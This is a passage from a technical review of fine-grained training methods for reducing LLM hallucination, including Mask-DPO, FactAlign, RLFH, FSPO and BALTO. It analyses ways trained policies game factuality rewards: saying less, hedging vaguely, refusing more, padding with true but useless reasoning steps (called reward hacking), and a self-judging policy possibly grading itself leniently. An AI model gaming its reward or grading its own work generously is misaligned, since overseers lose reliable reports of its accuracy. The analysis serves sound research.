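| Plain DPO, ANAH-v2 pairs | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | – | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |
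| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 520 | 453 | 53.4% | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5% |

The cleanest comparison is between plain DPO and Mask-DPO, which differ only in the mask. With the mask, the policy wrote 23% more correct sentences and 22% fewer false ones, which fits the claim that plain DPO suppresses true sentences in rejected answers. However, ANAH-v2 both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and it had itself been trained on the same collection of questions. On these 177 questions, FActScore, an outside checker, measured a gain of 2.1 points from the mask (23.4% to 25.6%), compared with 9.1 points by ANAH-v2. Gu and colleagues accept that using one model for both labelling and scoring risks reward hacking, but they consider the effect minor because both checkers rank the methods in the same order.

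The two checkers also give different results for how much the policy improved with training. ANAH-v2 counted 19% more correct sentences after training, while FActScore counted about the same number of supported claims per answer, 5.95 before and 5.90 after. This may be because many of the additional sentences contain little information, since ANAH-v2 counts a sentence without facts as correct.

Gu and colleagues' example supports this reading. Asked what a hei-tiki is, the untrained model described a Māori pendant of greenstone, traditionally worn by women, and the reference document confirms both details. The trained model called it "a carved pendant that typically depicts a child figure", mentioned neither greenstone nor women, and said that its exact purpose "is not well-documented", although the document gives several accounts of it. It referred to cultural heritage three times and ended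 by hoping that the answer had helped. This is one example, but Gu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the improvement. They also report that the trained model's text is more predictable to GPT-2 than the untrained model's, which they take as a sign that training did not harm quality, but blander text would also be more predictable.

On biographies, precision rose by 9 points, almost to the level of the 70-billion-parameter model. The number of claims fell by 43%, and the number of supported claims fell by more than a quarter. If training had simply deleted claims, about 78% of the deleted ones would have been unsupported, somewhat more than the 65% expected from deleting claims at random.

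FactTune's biographies scored 1.4 points lower on precision but kept nearly all the supported claims. Rough F1 scores calculated from the table's averages are 0.45 for the untrained model, 0.48 for Mask-DPO and 0.51 for FactTune at K = 20, and 0.35, 0.34 and 0.39 at K = 40. Whether Mask-DPO improved the biographies therefore depends on how much detail the reader wants, and FactTune, which uses whole-answer labels, scored higher at both values of K. Gu and colleagues published no biography results for plain DPO with their own annotator, so the effect of the mask alone on this task is unknown.

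Nothing in Mask-DPO discourages short answers. It picks pairs by the proportion of sentences that are true, so an answer with three true sentences scores higher than one with nine true sentences and one false. The loss covers only sentences that the policy wrote, so it doesn't penalize leaving out a true one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the same problem in plain DPO. The more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter because it lacks the false statements, so the policy learns to write shorter answers. They accept a pair only if its answers differ in length by at most about 10%. Mask-DPO's filters have no such condition.

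An earlier method related to Mask-DPO had a similar side effect. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) used a segment-level form of DPO (FDPO) to cut the hallucination rate of image descriptions by 41% in a human evaluation, but noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic.

### Where the training pairs come from

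The source of the answers matters more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues built the pairs from another model's answers (InternLM2-7B), the ANAH-v2 score after training was 59.4% instead of 77.5%. They also let Llama see the reference document while it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model, even though the document should have produced better pairs. The policy also wrote more than twice as many sentences as before. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two prompts. The policy may also have learned to write in as much detail as a model that can see the document, without seeing it.

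Small changes to the sampling had large effects on length. With answers sampled at a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the trained policy scored 76.0% and wrote 733 correct sentences, a third more than the default version's 548. TDPO, a token-level variant of DPO without a factuality mask, scored 71.0% and wrote 704 correct sentences. The default Mask-DPO has the highest share of correct sentences of the three, but a reader who wants more information might well prefer one of the others.

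Training also changed abilities unrelated to factual recall. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, while the score on GPQA, a set of science questions, rose by about five percentage points.

### The claim of generalisation

The test topics did not occur in training, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the improvement carries over to new topics. Adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. Training on 2,682 questions gave a score of 69.0% when each question covered a different topic, and 65.0% when the questions covered only 894 topics.

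Gu and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis about how models store knowledge. Each topic is a node in a graph, and a model hallucinates when it confuses a topic with its neighbours. Training on one topic would help the model distinguish it from its neighbours, making the model more accurate on those too. To test this, they split the training topics into those near to and those far from the test topics, measuring distance by the policy's own internal representations. Llama scored 73.4% after training on the near half and 68.9% after training on the far half, while two random halves differed by only 0.5 points. When they measured distance using other models' representations, the scores for the near and far halves differed by less than 1 point.

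The result suggests that topic similarity has some effect, but the model trained on the near half scored higher because it wrote far fewer false sentences, and it also wrote fewer correct ones (500 against 568). Training on other topics can only bring out facts that the policy already stored or change its habits, since it cannot supply missing facts about the test topics. A habit of saying less about uncertain matters would carry over to any topic.

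Gu and colleagues ran another test to show that training changed the model's knowledge and not only its choice of words. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. They reason that if training had only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. With 256 samples, it still scored only 81.0%, against 94.1% for the trained model. But the gap had narrowed from 22.9 points to 13.1. At any number of samples, a score based on proportions would also favour a model that writes fewer checkable statements, so the test cannot separate better knowledge from greater caution.

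### FactAlign's two kinds of label

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) had already avoided the mixed-pair problem by training without pairs. It used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. The log-ratio r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) measures how much more likely training has made an answer. KTO maximises σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable answers and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones, where z₀ is the average drift of the policy π from the reference model π₀. Training therefore makes desirable answers more likely relative to that average, and undesirable ones less likely.

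KTO doesn't need paired answers, so it can also train on single sentences. Huang and Chen treat each sentence as a reply to the prompt plus all the sentences before it, and label it desirable only if the checker finds support for every claim in it. In the Curie example, all eight sentences would give a training signal in the right direction. The false date in the better answer, which Mask-DPO ignores, would get a penalty.

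The strict label biases the sentence-level loss towards sentences with fewer claims. If each claim has an 80% chance of support and errors are independent, a sentence with one claim passes 80% of the time and a sentence with four claims only 41% of the time. Like the Mask-DPO loss, the sentence-level loss also has no term for sentences that the policy omits.

The second label, for the complete answer, pushes the other way. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. While an answer has at most K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to

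F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

for S supported claims out of T. An answer with 55 claims, all of them true, scores 0.71 and counts as undesirable. An answer with 100 claims, 24 of them false, scores 0.76 and counts as desirable. Even a flawless answer needs more than 60 claims to pass.

Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected F1 if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1. At the threshold, a claim with a 38% chance of being right is worth including. Under a precision score, adding a claim would help only if it were more likely to be right than the answer's average claim, so a policy at 80% precision would gain by leaving out claims that it had a 75% chance of getting right.

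FactAlign adds the two losses, giving the sentence-level loss double weight, and mixes in UltraFeedback, a large set of general preference data. The checker uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and passages from Wikipedia. Training runs in three rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo writes 30 new prompts for each of 38 topics, the current policy answers them, and the checker labels the answers, which are then added to the training data. New answers matter because old ones stop resembling what the policy writes.

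### What FactAlign gained

Huang and Chen evaluated three small models on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects such as people, places and companies. They also asked the models for as many details and examples as possible, which favours long answers. The supported and unsupported counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the published claim totals and precision.

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@100 |
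|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 66.8 | 52 | 15 | 77.4% | 61.7 |
| Gemma-2B with FactAlign | 135.1 | 108 | 28 | 79.6% | 86.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 81.5 | 61 | 21 | 74.4% | 66.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini with FactAlign | 106.7 | 84 | 23 | 78.3% | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 121.5 | 87 | 34 | 71.9% | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with FactAlign | 132.6 | 104 | 29 | 78.5% | 87.3 |

Gemma-2B had the largest gain in F1, mostly because it wrote more. After training, its answers contained twice as many supported claims but also nearly twice as many unsupported ones. Huang and Chen describe the main effect as greater output at about the same precision. Llama-3-8B, which already wrote long answers, looks more like it became more accurate, with about 19% more supported claims and 16% fewer unsupported ones. These counts don't show whether the new claims are as specific as the old ones or whether they address the question.

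Huang and Chen's ablations, run on Gemma-2B for a single round, better separate the effects of each part of the method. The starting policy had a precision of 77.4%. Training on the general preference data alone lowered it to 69.9%, adding the answer-level factuality labels raised it to 73.3%, and adding the sentence-level loss raised it to 78.4%. F1@100 rose at each step, from 61.7 to 68.9, 73.1 and 77.1. Solving the F1 formula for T, the number of claims per answer, gives about 97, 100 and 97 for the three trained versions. So in the first round, nearly all the growth in length came from the general data, and the sentence-level loss improved precision without shortening the answers much. Two more rounds of the full method raised the number of claims per answer to 135.

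This dependence on general data is a weakness. Without it, F1@100 fell to 61.3 and precision to 65.7%, and the policy often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues also saw F1@100 fall when they retrained FactAlign without that data. Changing the threshold had a smaller effect. F1@100 was 77.1 with a threshold of 0.75, which splits the answers about evenly between the two labels, compared with 74.3 at 0.65 and 73.7 at 0.85.

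Huang and Chen tested generalisation by training on 19 of the 38 topics. F1@100 was 76.5 on those topics and 72.2 on the other 19. Training on general preference data alone gave 69.5 and 68.2, so the factuality labels added 7 points on the training topics and 4 on the new ones.

In a last experiment, they labelled some answers by precision and others by recall, and varied the proportions. The policy reached its highest precision with only precision labels and its highest recall with only recall labels. Mixtures fell in between, so the choice of label largely determines whether the policy learns to say less or more.

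## Per-token rewards for checked statements and reasoning steps: RLFH and FSPO

Mask-DPO and FactAlign train on answers that a checker has already labelled, and those labels fit the policy's output less well as it changes. RLFH and FSPO return to reinforcement learning, in which the checker labels new answers from the current policy throughout training. RLFH scores each statement in an answer, while FSPO scores each sentence of reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In both, the policy answers from memory and the checker uses Wikipedia passages, so the results measure factual accuracy.

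### RLFH: the policy checks its own statements

In RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), the model being trained also fact-checks its own responses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia.

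1. The policy answers a question. It then splits its answer into sentences and lists the factual statements in each, dropping sentences that state no facts.
2. A search fetches Wikipedia passages for each statement. The policy reads them and labels the statement correct, wrong or vague, where vague means that the passages don't settle the matter. Correct and wrong statements that the answer hedged have labels of their own.
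3. The policy rates how informative each statement is, from 5 (it answers the question) to 1 (it is useless or irrelevant).
4. A string-matching algorithm locates each statement in its sentence and each sentence in the answer. The last token of a statement receives a truthfulness reward, and the last token of a sentence receives an informativeness reward.
5. PPO updates the policy with these rewards.

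The truthfulness reward is f · |g|, where f depends on the verdict and g on the rating. The informativeness reward for a sentence with N statements is

1.2 · log( 1 + max(−0.9, g₁ + … + g_N) )

Wen and colleagues chose different values for the two models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| f for correct, hedged correct | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| f for vague | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| f for hedged wrong, wrong | −1.5, −1.7 | −2.0, −2.2 |
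| g for ratings 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.25, 1.0, 0.75, 0.1, −0.2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, −0.1 |

Suppose the policy writes "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911". The place is correct, but he was born in 1912. If both statements have a rating of 3, then with the Qwen values "London" gets a reward of 0.45 × 0.75 = +0.34 and "1911" gets −1.7 × 0.75 = −1.28. The informativeness reward at the end of the sentence is 1.2 · log(1 + 1.5) = +1.10, assuming a natural logarithm. The table compares this sentence with the policy's alternatives.

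| Sentence | Truthfulness | Informativeness | Total, Qwen values | Total, Llama values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in London in 1911 | −0.94 | +1.10 | +0.16 | −0.45 |
| Born in London in 1912 | +0.68 | +1.10 | +1.77 | +1.47 |
| Born in London | +0.34 | +0.67 | +1.01 | +0.87 |
| Born in London in the 1910s (decade rated 2) | +0.38 | +0.74 | +1.12 | +1.33 |
| A refusal, with no statements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

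The correct date earns the most, but the policy can recover over half of the difference by leaving the date out, which doesn't require knowing the answer. With the Llama values, the vague version earns nearly as much as the exact date, and it would earn the same if the judge rated the decade 3 instead of 2.

PPO passes the informativeness reward back to earlier tokens, which weakens the penalty on the false year. Wen and colleagues used λ = 0.95. If γ is 1, the value model predicts zero and the full stop comes right after the year, the advantage of "1911" is −1.28 + 0.95 × 1.10 = −0.23. This is still negative from the first update, unlike the advantage of the false word in the boiling-water example from Fine-Grained RLHF.

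### What the informativeness reward does

Wen and colleagues added the informativeness reward to stop the policy from refusing most questions or answering too briefly. Their ablations vary the size of the rewarded unit and the judge but always keep this reward, so they do not directly measure its effect.

With the Qwen reward values, adding a sentence that contains one statement rated 3 raises the expected total reward if the statement has more than a 37% chance of being correct. Without the informativeness reward, the chance would have to exceed 79%. The corresponding figures for Llama are 55% and 92%. A 7-billion-parameter model writing biographies is right about half the time, so training it with the truthfulness reward alone would lead it to say very little.

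The reward also discourages filler. With the Qwen values, a sentence containing one true but useless statement (rating 1) earns about −0.18. A sentence with one supplementary fact (rating 2) earns +0.16 with the Qwen values and +0.68 with the Llama values, so the reward encourages Llama much more strongly to add such facts.

### Higher precision, often from fewer facts

Wen and colleagues tested the policies on 256 questions from HotpotQA and 191 from SQuADv2, both based on Wikipedia, and on the biography requests from *FActScore*. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model than either policy, checked the answers. The table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after training. "Correct" counts only claims that are also relevant. Precision is averaged over answers, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the counts.

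| Policy | Test set | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Prompts answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% | 81.3% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 46.7% → 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
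| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% | 77.7% → 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 48.7% → 55.8% |

Precision rose in all six rows, but for different reasons in the two models. Qwen mostly wrote less. On HotpotQA, its answers lost an average of 1.8 correct claims and 1.1 incorrect ones. Incorrect claims made up 38% of this net loss and 34% of all claims before training, so the cuts were close to random. The cuts to biographies were more selective (69% of the net loss was incorrect claims, against 53% of all claims before training), but Qwen also declined many more requests. If the claim counts exclude refusals, as *FActScore* does, the number of correct claims per biography requested fell by about a third. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe the trained model as more conservative.

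After training, Llama's answers to HotpotQA questions contained about a third more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones, a change that omitting claims cannot explain. The original answers were short, and some of the new claims may be the kind of side facts that the reward values favour. On biographies, the number of correct claims barely changed, though Llama also declined more requests.

The other explanations are harder to exclude. On 5,000 held-out HotpotQA questions, the average informativeness rating of Qwen's statements rose, so filler is unlikely there. But the ratings measure whether a statement helps to answer the question, not how exact it is, and nothing else measured vagueness. As for verifier errors, the evaluator was not the judge used in training, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy a lenient judge would be unlikely to improve on the evaluator too, unless the two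 models made the same mistakes. The evaluator's scores correlated closely with human judgements for biographies by two OpenAI models (0.92 and 0.91) and less closely for PerplexityAI, a search-based system, where it rated 71% of claims as supported and people rated 80% as supported.

Wen and colleagues also tested reward density by summing the feedback into one reward per answer or attaching it to the ends of sentences. Llama's average precision across the three test sets was 63.9% before training, 64.7% with whole-answer rewards, 66.9% with sentence rewards and 68.6% with statement rewards. Finer rewards also preserved more content, with Llama making 3.6, 5.3 and 6.2 correct claims per HotpotQA answer, respectively. Qwen's precision rose less, from 63.8% to 65.1%, 65.5% and 66.8%, and finer rewards went with shorter answers and more refusals. The Llama result is good evidence that dense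 rewards can improve a model more than the same feedback combined into one number, while Qwen seems mainly to have become cautious faster.

### When the policy supplies its own reward

A model that grades itself could raise its reward by grading more generously. PPO trains RLFH's policy only on its answers, but the same parameters produce the verdicts, so each update may also change how the policy grades statements. It might accept more doubtful statements or fail to list the false ones. Wen and colleagues warn that a model may make errors and validate them at the same time, leaving people with little chance of noticing.

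Two features of the design reduce the risk. The policy judges statements against retrieved passages, so a model that would wrongly give Turing's birth year as 1911 can still find 1912 in the text. The example in the published prompt also includes the reference answer to the question. The policy therefore relies more on the supplied text than on its own memory, though it can still misread a passage.

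In an ablation, average precision was 66.8% for Qwen and 67.5% for Llama when a frozen copy of the untrained model was the judge, and 66.8% and 68.6% when the policy being trained was the judge. Self-judging did no visible harm, but these runs lasted at most three hours on eight GPUs, and a longer run would give the judge more time to drift.

The choice of judge had a much larger effect on length. Llama's biographies averaged 17.3 correct claims when Llama judged itself, 6.8 with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, and 5.7 with DeepSeekV2-Lite. Their precision differed by only a few points. The penalty for a wrong or unverifiable statement is about ten times the reward for a correct one, so a slightly stricter judge can make most statements not worth including.

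### Why rewarding only the final answer might produce false reasoning

FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization) applies a similar check to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this makes models hallucinate more. They compared models before and after reasoning training on three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and HaluEval-QA requires models to pick the correct one of two candidate answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training. On HaluEval-QA, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 70.6%. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that only V3 had answered correctly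 and traced most of R1's failures to false intermediate steps.

OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, is an exception to the pattern in their results because it scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. Several of the other reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, not through reinforcement learning.

Li and Ng explain the pattern with three theoretical results. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy answers correctly with probability p, the gradient from one sampled answer is ∇ log π(y | x) with probability p and zero with probability 1 − p.

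- The variance of the gradient is of order p(1 − p) times the squared length of ∇ log π. For small p it is large compared with the mean. At p = 1%, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, so training gets no signal from 99 samples and a large jump from the hundredth.
- To find rare correct answers, the policy has to keep trying varied outputs, and varied outputs include more false ones.
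- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 0 every time. The gradient is also 0, so nothing moves the policy away from its error.

These results explain why training on final answers may be unstable or fail to remove an error, but not why it would make a model less truthful. They also don't account for GRPO's comparison between answers in a group. If one answer is correct, the wrong ones receive negative advantages, so the third result applies only when every answer in the group is wrong.

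A simpler explanation is that rewarding a correct final answer raises the probability of every token before it, including false steps that didn't prevent the correct answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on questions with a supporting passage in the prompt, so they measured faithfulness to that passage. Under GRPO with answer rewards alone, the final answers became more faithful while the reasoning became less so. Even before this training, 67% of the model's answers to questions about news articles were faithful, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unfaithful sentences.

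### FSPO: the verifier sets the sign of the advantage

FSPO splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each against Wikipedia passages that come with the training question. The verifier, HHEM-2.1, is a classifier that judges whether a text supports a sentence. A sentence scores +1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check". The reward for the whole output is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage Aᵢ for each output i, and FSPO then changes the advantage sentence by sentence. If the score of sentence j is sⱼ, its tokens receive

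Âᵢ,ₜ = sⱼ · |Aᵢ| if sⱼ is +1 or −1, and Âᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ if sⱼ is 0

The verifier thus determines whether a sentence is rewarded or penalized, and the advantage of the whole output determines by how much. In an output with an advantage of +0.9, a contradicted sentence receives −0.9 and the rest keep +0.9. In a bad output with an advantage of −1.2, an entailed sentence receives +1.2, more than it would in the good output. In an output of exactly average quality, the advantage is zero, so a false sentence receives no penalty.

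The rule rewards any sentence that repeats the evidence, even if the sentence doesn't help reach the answer. It also doesn't check whether one step follows from another. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) objects that methods such as FSPO and RLFH depend largely on external knowledge to detect errors and give little insight into how hallucinations arise over several reasoning steps.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,500 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems had no evidence to check against, so the models learned from them through ordinary GRPO. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and AIME 2024 contains 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

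| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 6.7 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 13.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

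These gains come from both FSPO's sentence scores and ordinary reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics. To separate the two effects, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with answer rewards alone, and again with the average sentence score added to the reward but no change of sign. FSPO scored higher than both throughout training on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. The second comparison is more useful because both methods used the same verdicts, but only FSPO applied them to particular sentences. Using more than 2,000 training questions with evidence didn't help, and with 8,000 the MATH-500 score dropped.

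FSPO's responses were about as long as those of plain GRPO, so shorter text does not explain its advantage. HaluEval-QA makes the model pick one of two candidates, which also leaves little room for vague, padded or withheld answers. But some of the improvement on this benchmark may come from learning the required answer format. Random guessing would score about 50%, yet two of the untrained models scored below 40%, and one distilled reasoning model scored 11.6%. These low scores probably include many replies that the scoring program could not match to a candidate.

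On TruthfulQA and HalluQA, Li and Ng report only the share of truthful answers and did not measure how informative they were, so a model could have raised its score by being vague or abstaining. The verifier, HHEM-2.1, played no part in the grading, so its mistakes can't have inflated any of these scores, but they do affect the training signal. Nie and colleagues compared HHEM-2.1 with human labels on 200 responses and found a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, so training penalizes some true steps and rewards some false ones.

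### Guarding against true but useless steps

FaithRL, from Nie and colleagues, uses the same verifier but gives each reasoning sentence its own reward of +1 or −1 only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every token receives −1, however faithful the reasoning. Whether or not the answer is correct, training also cuts the reasoning just before the first sentence the verifier finds unfaithful and has the policy continue from there. This gives GRPO a pair of outputs that differ only after the cut.

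Because each correct step earned +1, the policy wrote correct steps that added nothing, a form of reward hacking. Nie and colleagues added two penalties to counter this. The first applies to any faithful sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and it grows each time the policy repeats the same point. The second applies to repeated word sequences. Removing the first penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy only from 62.3% to 61.1%, while removing the second lowered it to 54.7%. Removing the cut-and-continue step lowered it to 54.3%.

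Across three small reasoning models and five question sets, FaithRL improved answer accuracy by 7.29% and faithfulness by 1.73% on average over the best competing method. Accuracy was measured as word overlap with a reference answer, which omission, filler and verifier errors cannot easily raise and a vague answer would usually lower, so the answers did get better. It is less clear whether the reasoning improved. The share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21% to 8% where the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly, but another language model judged faithfulness. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also generated only about an eighth as many tokens during training as it did under plain GRPO.

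### Counting words instead of checking facts

Repeated fact-checking is slow, so Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replace it with a method called CorVer. It uses a small model to extract the subject and object of each sentence, then counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The reward for a sentence is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. The reward for the final answer is +2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong or missing. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

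The signal is crude. One response stated that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 Stanley Cup Finals with a game 5 victory on 19 May. The deciding win came in game 6, on 27 May, but the sentence still earned +0.1 because the extractor looked only at who had beaten whom. The count did correctly penalize the invented claim that Ella Fitzgerald's mother was called "Height Fitzgerald", which GPT-4o-mini had accepted.

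Fan and colleagues tested factual accuracy on five sets of short questions, with no documents in the prompt. CorVer scored highest in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other factuality rewards, including FSPO and a version of RLFH with an external judge, and trained 5.5 to 10.4 times faster on the two models they timed. Their ablation on Llama-3.2-3B shows roughly where the gain came from. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy was 30.3% before training and 32.6% with answer and format rewards alone. Adding the word-count scores as a single average for each response gave 35.5%, and applying each score to its own sentence gave 37.7%. They ran each version only once.

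Refusals and empty answers score zero in these tests, and all other answers must match a reference answer, so abstention and omission cannot explain the gains. The matching rule accepted a fragment of the reference answer, which might favour vague replies, but CorVer's lead over FSPO grew when Fan and colleagues removed that allowance. The grading did not use the word counts, so the policy could not raise its test scores by exploiting errors in its reward.

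Fan and colleagues also checked the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,000 questions. Supported claims rose from 1.29 to 1.44 per response, while unsupported ones stayed at about 0.25, so precision rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. Nobody checked whether the added claims were relevant, so some may be filler.

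## Penalising only the wrong tokens: BALTO

RLFH and FSPO reward or penalize a whole statement or sentence, although often only a name or a number in it is wrong. BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization) penalizes only the wrong words. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) published it in June 2026. Their models answered from documents in the prompt, and a verifier checked the answers against the same documents, so the results below concern faithfulness to those documents.

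The method starts from a pilot study in which Qwen3-8B answered questions from FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark whose answers must rest on figures in the supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated (the median was 1.87%). Yet when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination. Groups in which at least five answers contained hallucinations accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

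Given these figures, a whole-answer reward looks wasteful. If a clean answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, an answer with one wrong percentage gets the same score as an answer with ten. If all eight answers in a group contain an error, they all score 0 and provide no training signal for GRPO.

### From a false claim to its wrong tokens

The verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, does all the checking in one pass. It lists the factual claims in an answer, finds the matching passage for each and decides whether the passage supports the claim. For each unsupported claim, it copies the shortest fragment that contains the error. If an answer says that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the percentage is wrong, the fragment is "11.4%".

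A matching program finds the fragment in the answer, ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation if necessary, and identifies its token positions. If the verifier can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong. Asking for the fragments adds only about 3% to the checking time, because the verifier has already found the errors while judging the claims.

Let N⁻ be the number of wrong tokens in an answer and N⁺ the number of tokens in supported claims. The advantage of token t is

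Aₜ = −1, if the token is wrong

Aₜ = N⁻ / N⁺, if the token belongs to a supported claim

Aₜ = 0, for every other token

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has 2 wrong tokens and 20 faithful ones. The other 78 don't count, because they lie outside any claim or are correct words inside a false claim. BALTO gives each wrong token −1 and each faithful token 2/20 = +0.1, so the penalties add up to −2 and the credits to +2. It then divides the update by the 22 tokens that count. Under GRPO with the 1-or-0 reward, if half the answers in the group had errors, all 100 tokens would get −1, including the 20 faithful ones.

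In an answer without errors, N⁻ is 0 and every token gets a reward of 0. *BALTO* explains this as a guard against padding, since a policy rewarded for clean answers could earn more by adding safe claims. Refusals contain no claims, so they also get 0. The rule therefore does not directly reward refusals, unlike a reward that counts a refusal as a clean answer.

As with the date of Kakru's promotion, a penalty on "11.4%" only makes the other candidates for the same position more likely. Credit for a correct year elsewhere in the answer has no direct effect on that choice, and the correct percentage gets credit of its own only if it appears in a sampled answer that has an error somewhere else. The researchers' description of the balance as moving probability from hallucinated content to faithful content is therefore only loosely true. The method probably works as well as it does because the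 right figure is in the prompt, so it is often the next most likely candidate.

The rule also gives faithful tokens more credit in worse answers. With 10 wrong tokens instead of 2, the same 20 faithful tokens would get +0.5 each.

### The argument about noise

*BALTO* gives a theoretical reason to expect steadier training. Before clipping and length scaling, one answer's update is a weighted sum Σ wₜ gₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t and wₜ is that token's weight. GRPO gives every token the same weight A, whereas BALTO gives most tokens a weight of zero, so its sum covers fewer tokens and should vary less from sample to sample.

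The proof fixes the reward and the labels of an answer with T tokens and makes two assumptions. First, all token gradients have the same covariance matrix, and any two tokens share a multiple of it set by their correlation. Second, the average correlation between tokens is not negative. If σ² is the variance of one token's gradient, then

variance under GRPO ≥ T · σ²

variance under BALTO ≤ 4 · E[(N⁻)²] · σ²

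The factor of 4 comes from the worst case, in which the gradients of the wrong tokens always move in the opposite direction to those of the faithful tokens. Because penalties and credits have opposite signs, their effects then add up. Each has a total size of N⁻, so the variance is at most (2N⁻)² · σ². BALTO is therefore guaranteed to vary less if 4 · E[(N⁻)²] is below T. The example easily meets this condition, since 4 · E[(N⁻)²] is 16 and T is 100.

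As the researchers point out, a small share of wrong tokens is not enough for the guarantee to hold. One side of the condition grows with the square of the number of errors, so if exactly 2.77% of an answer's tokens are wrong, the condition holds only for answers of up to about 325 tokens.

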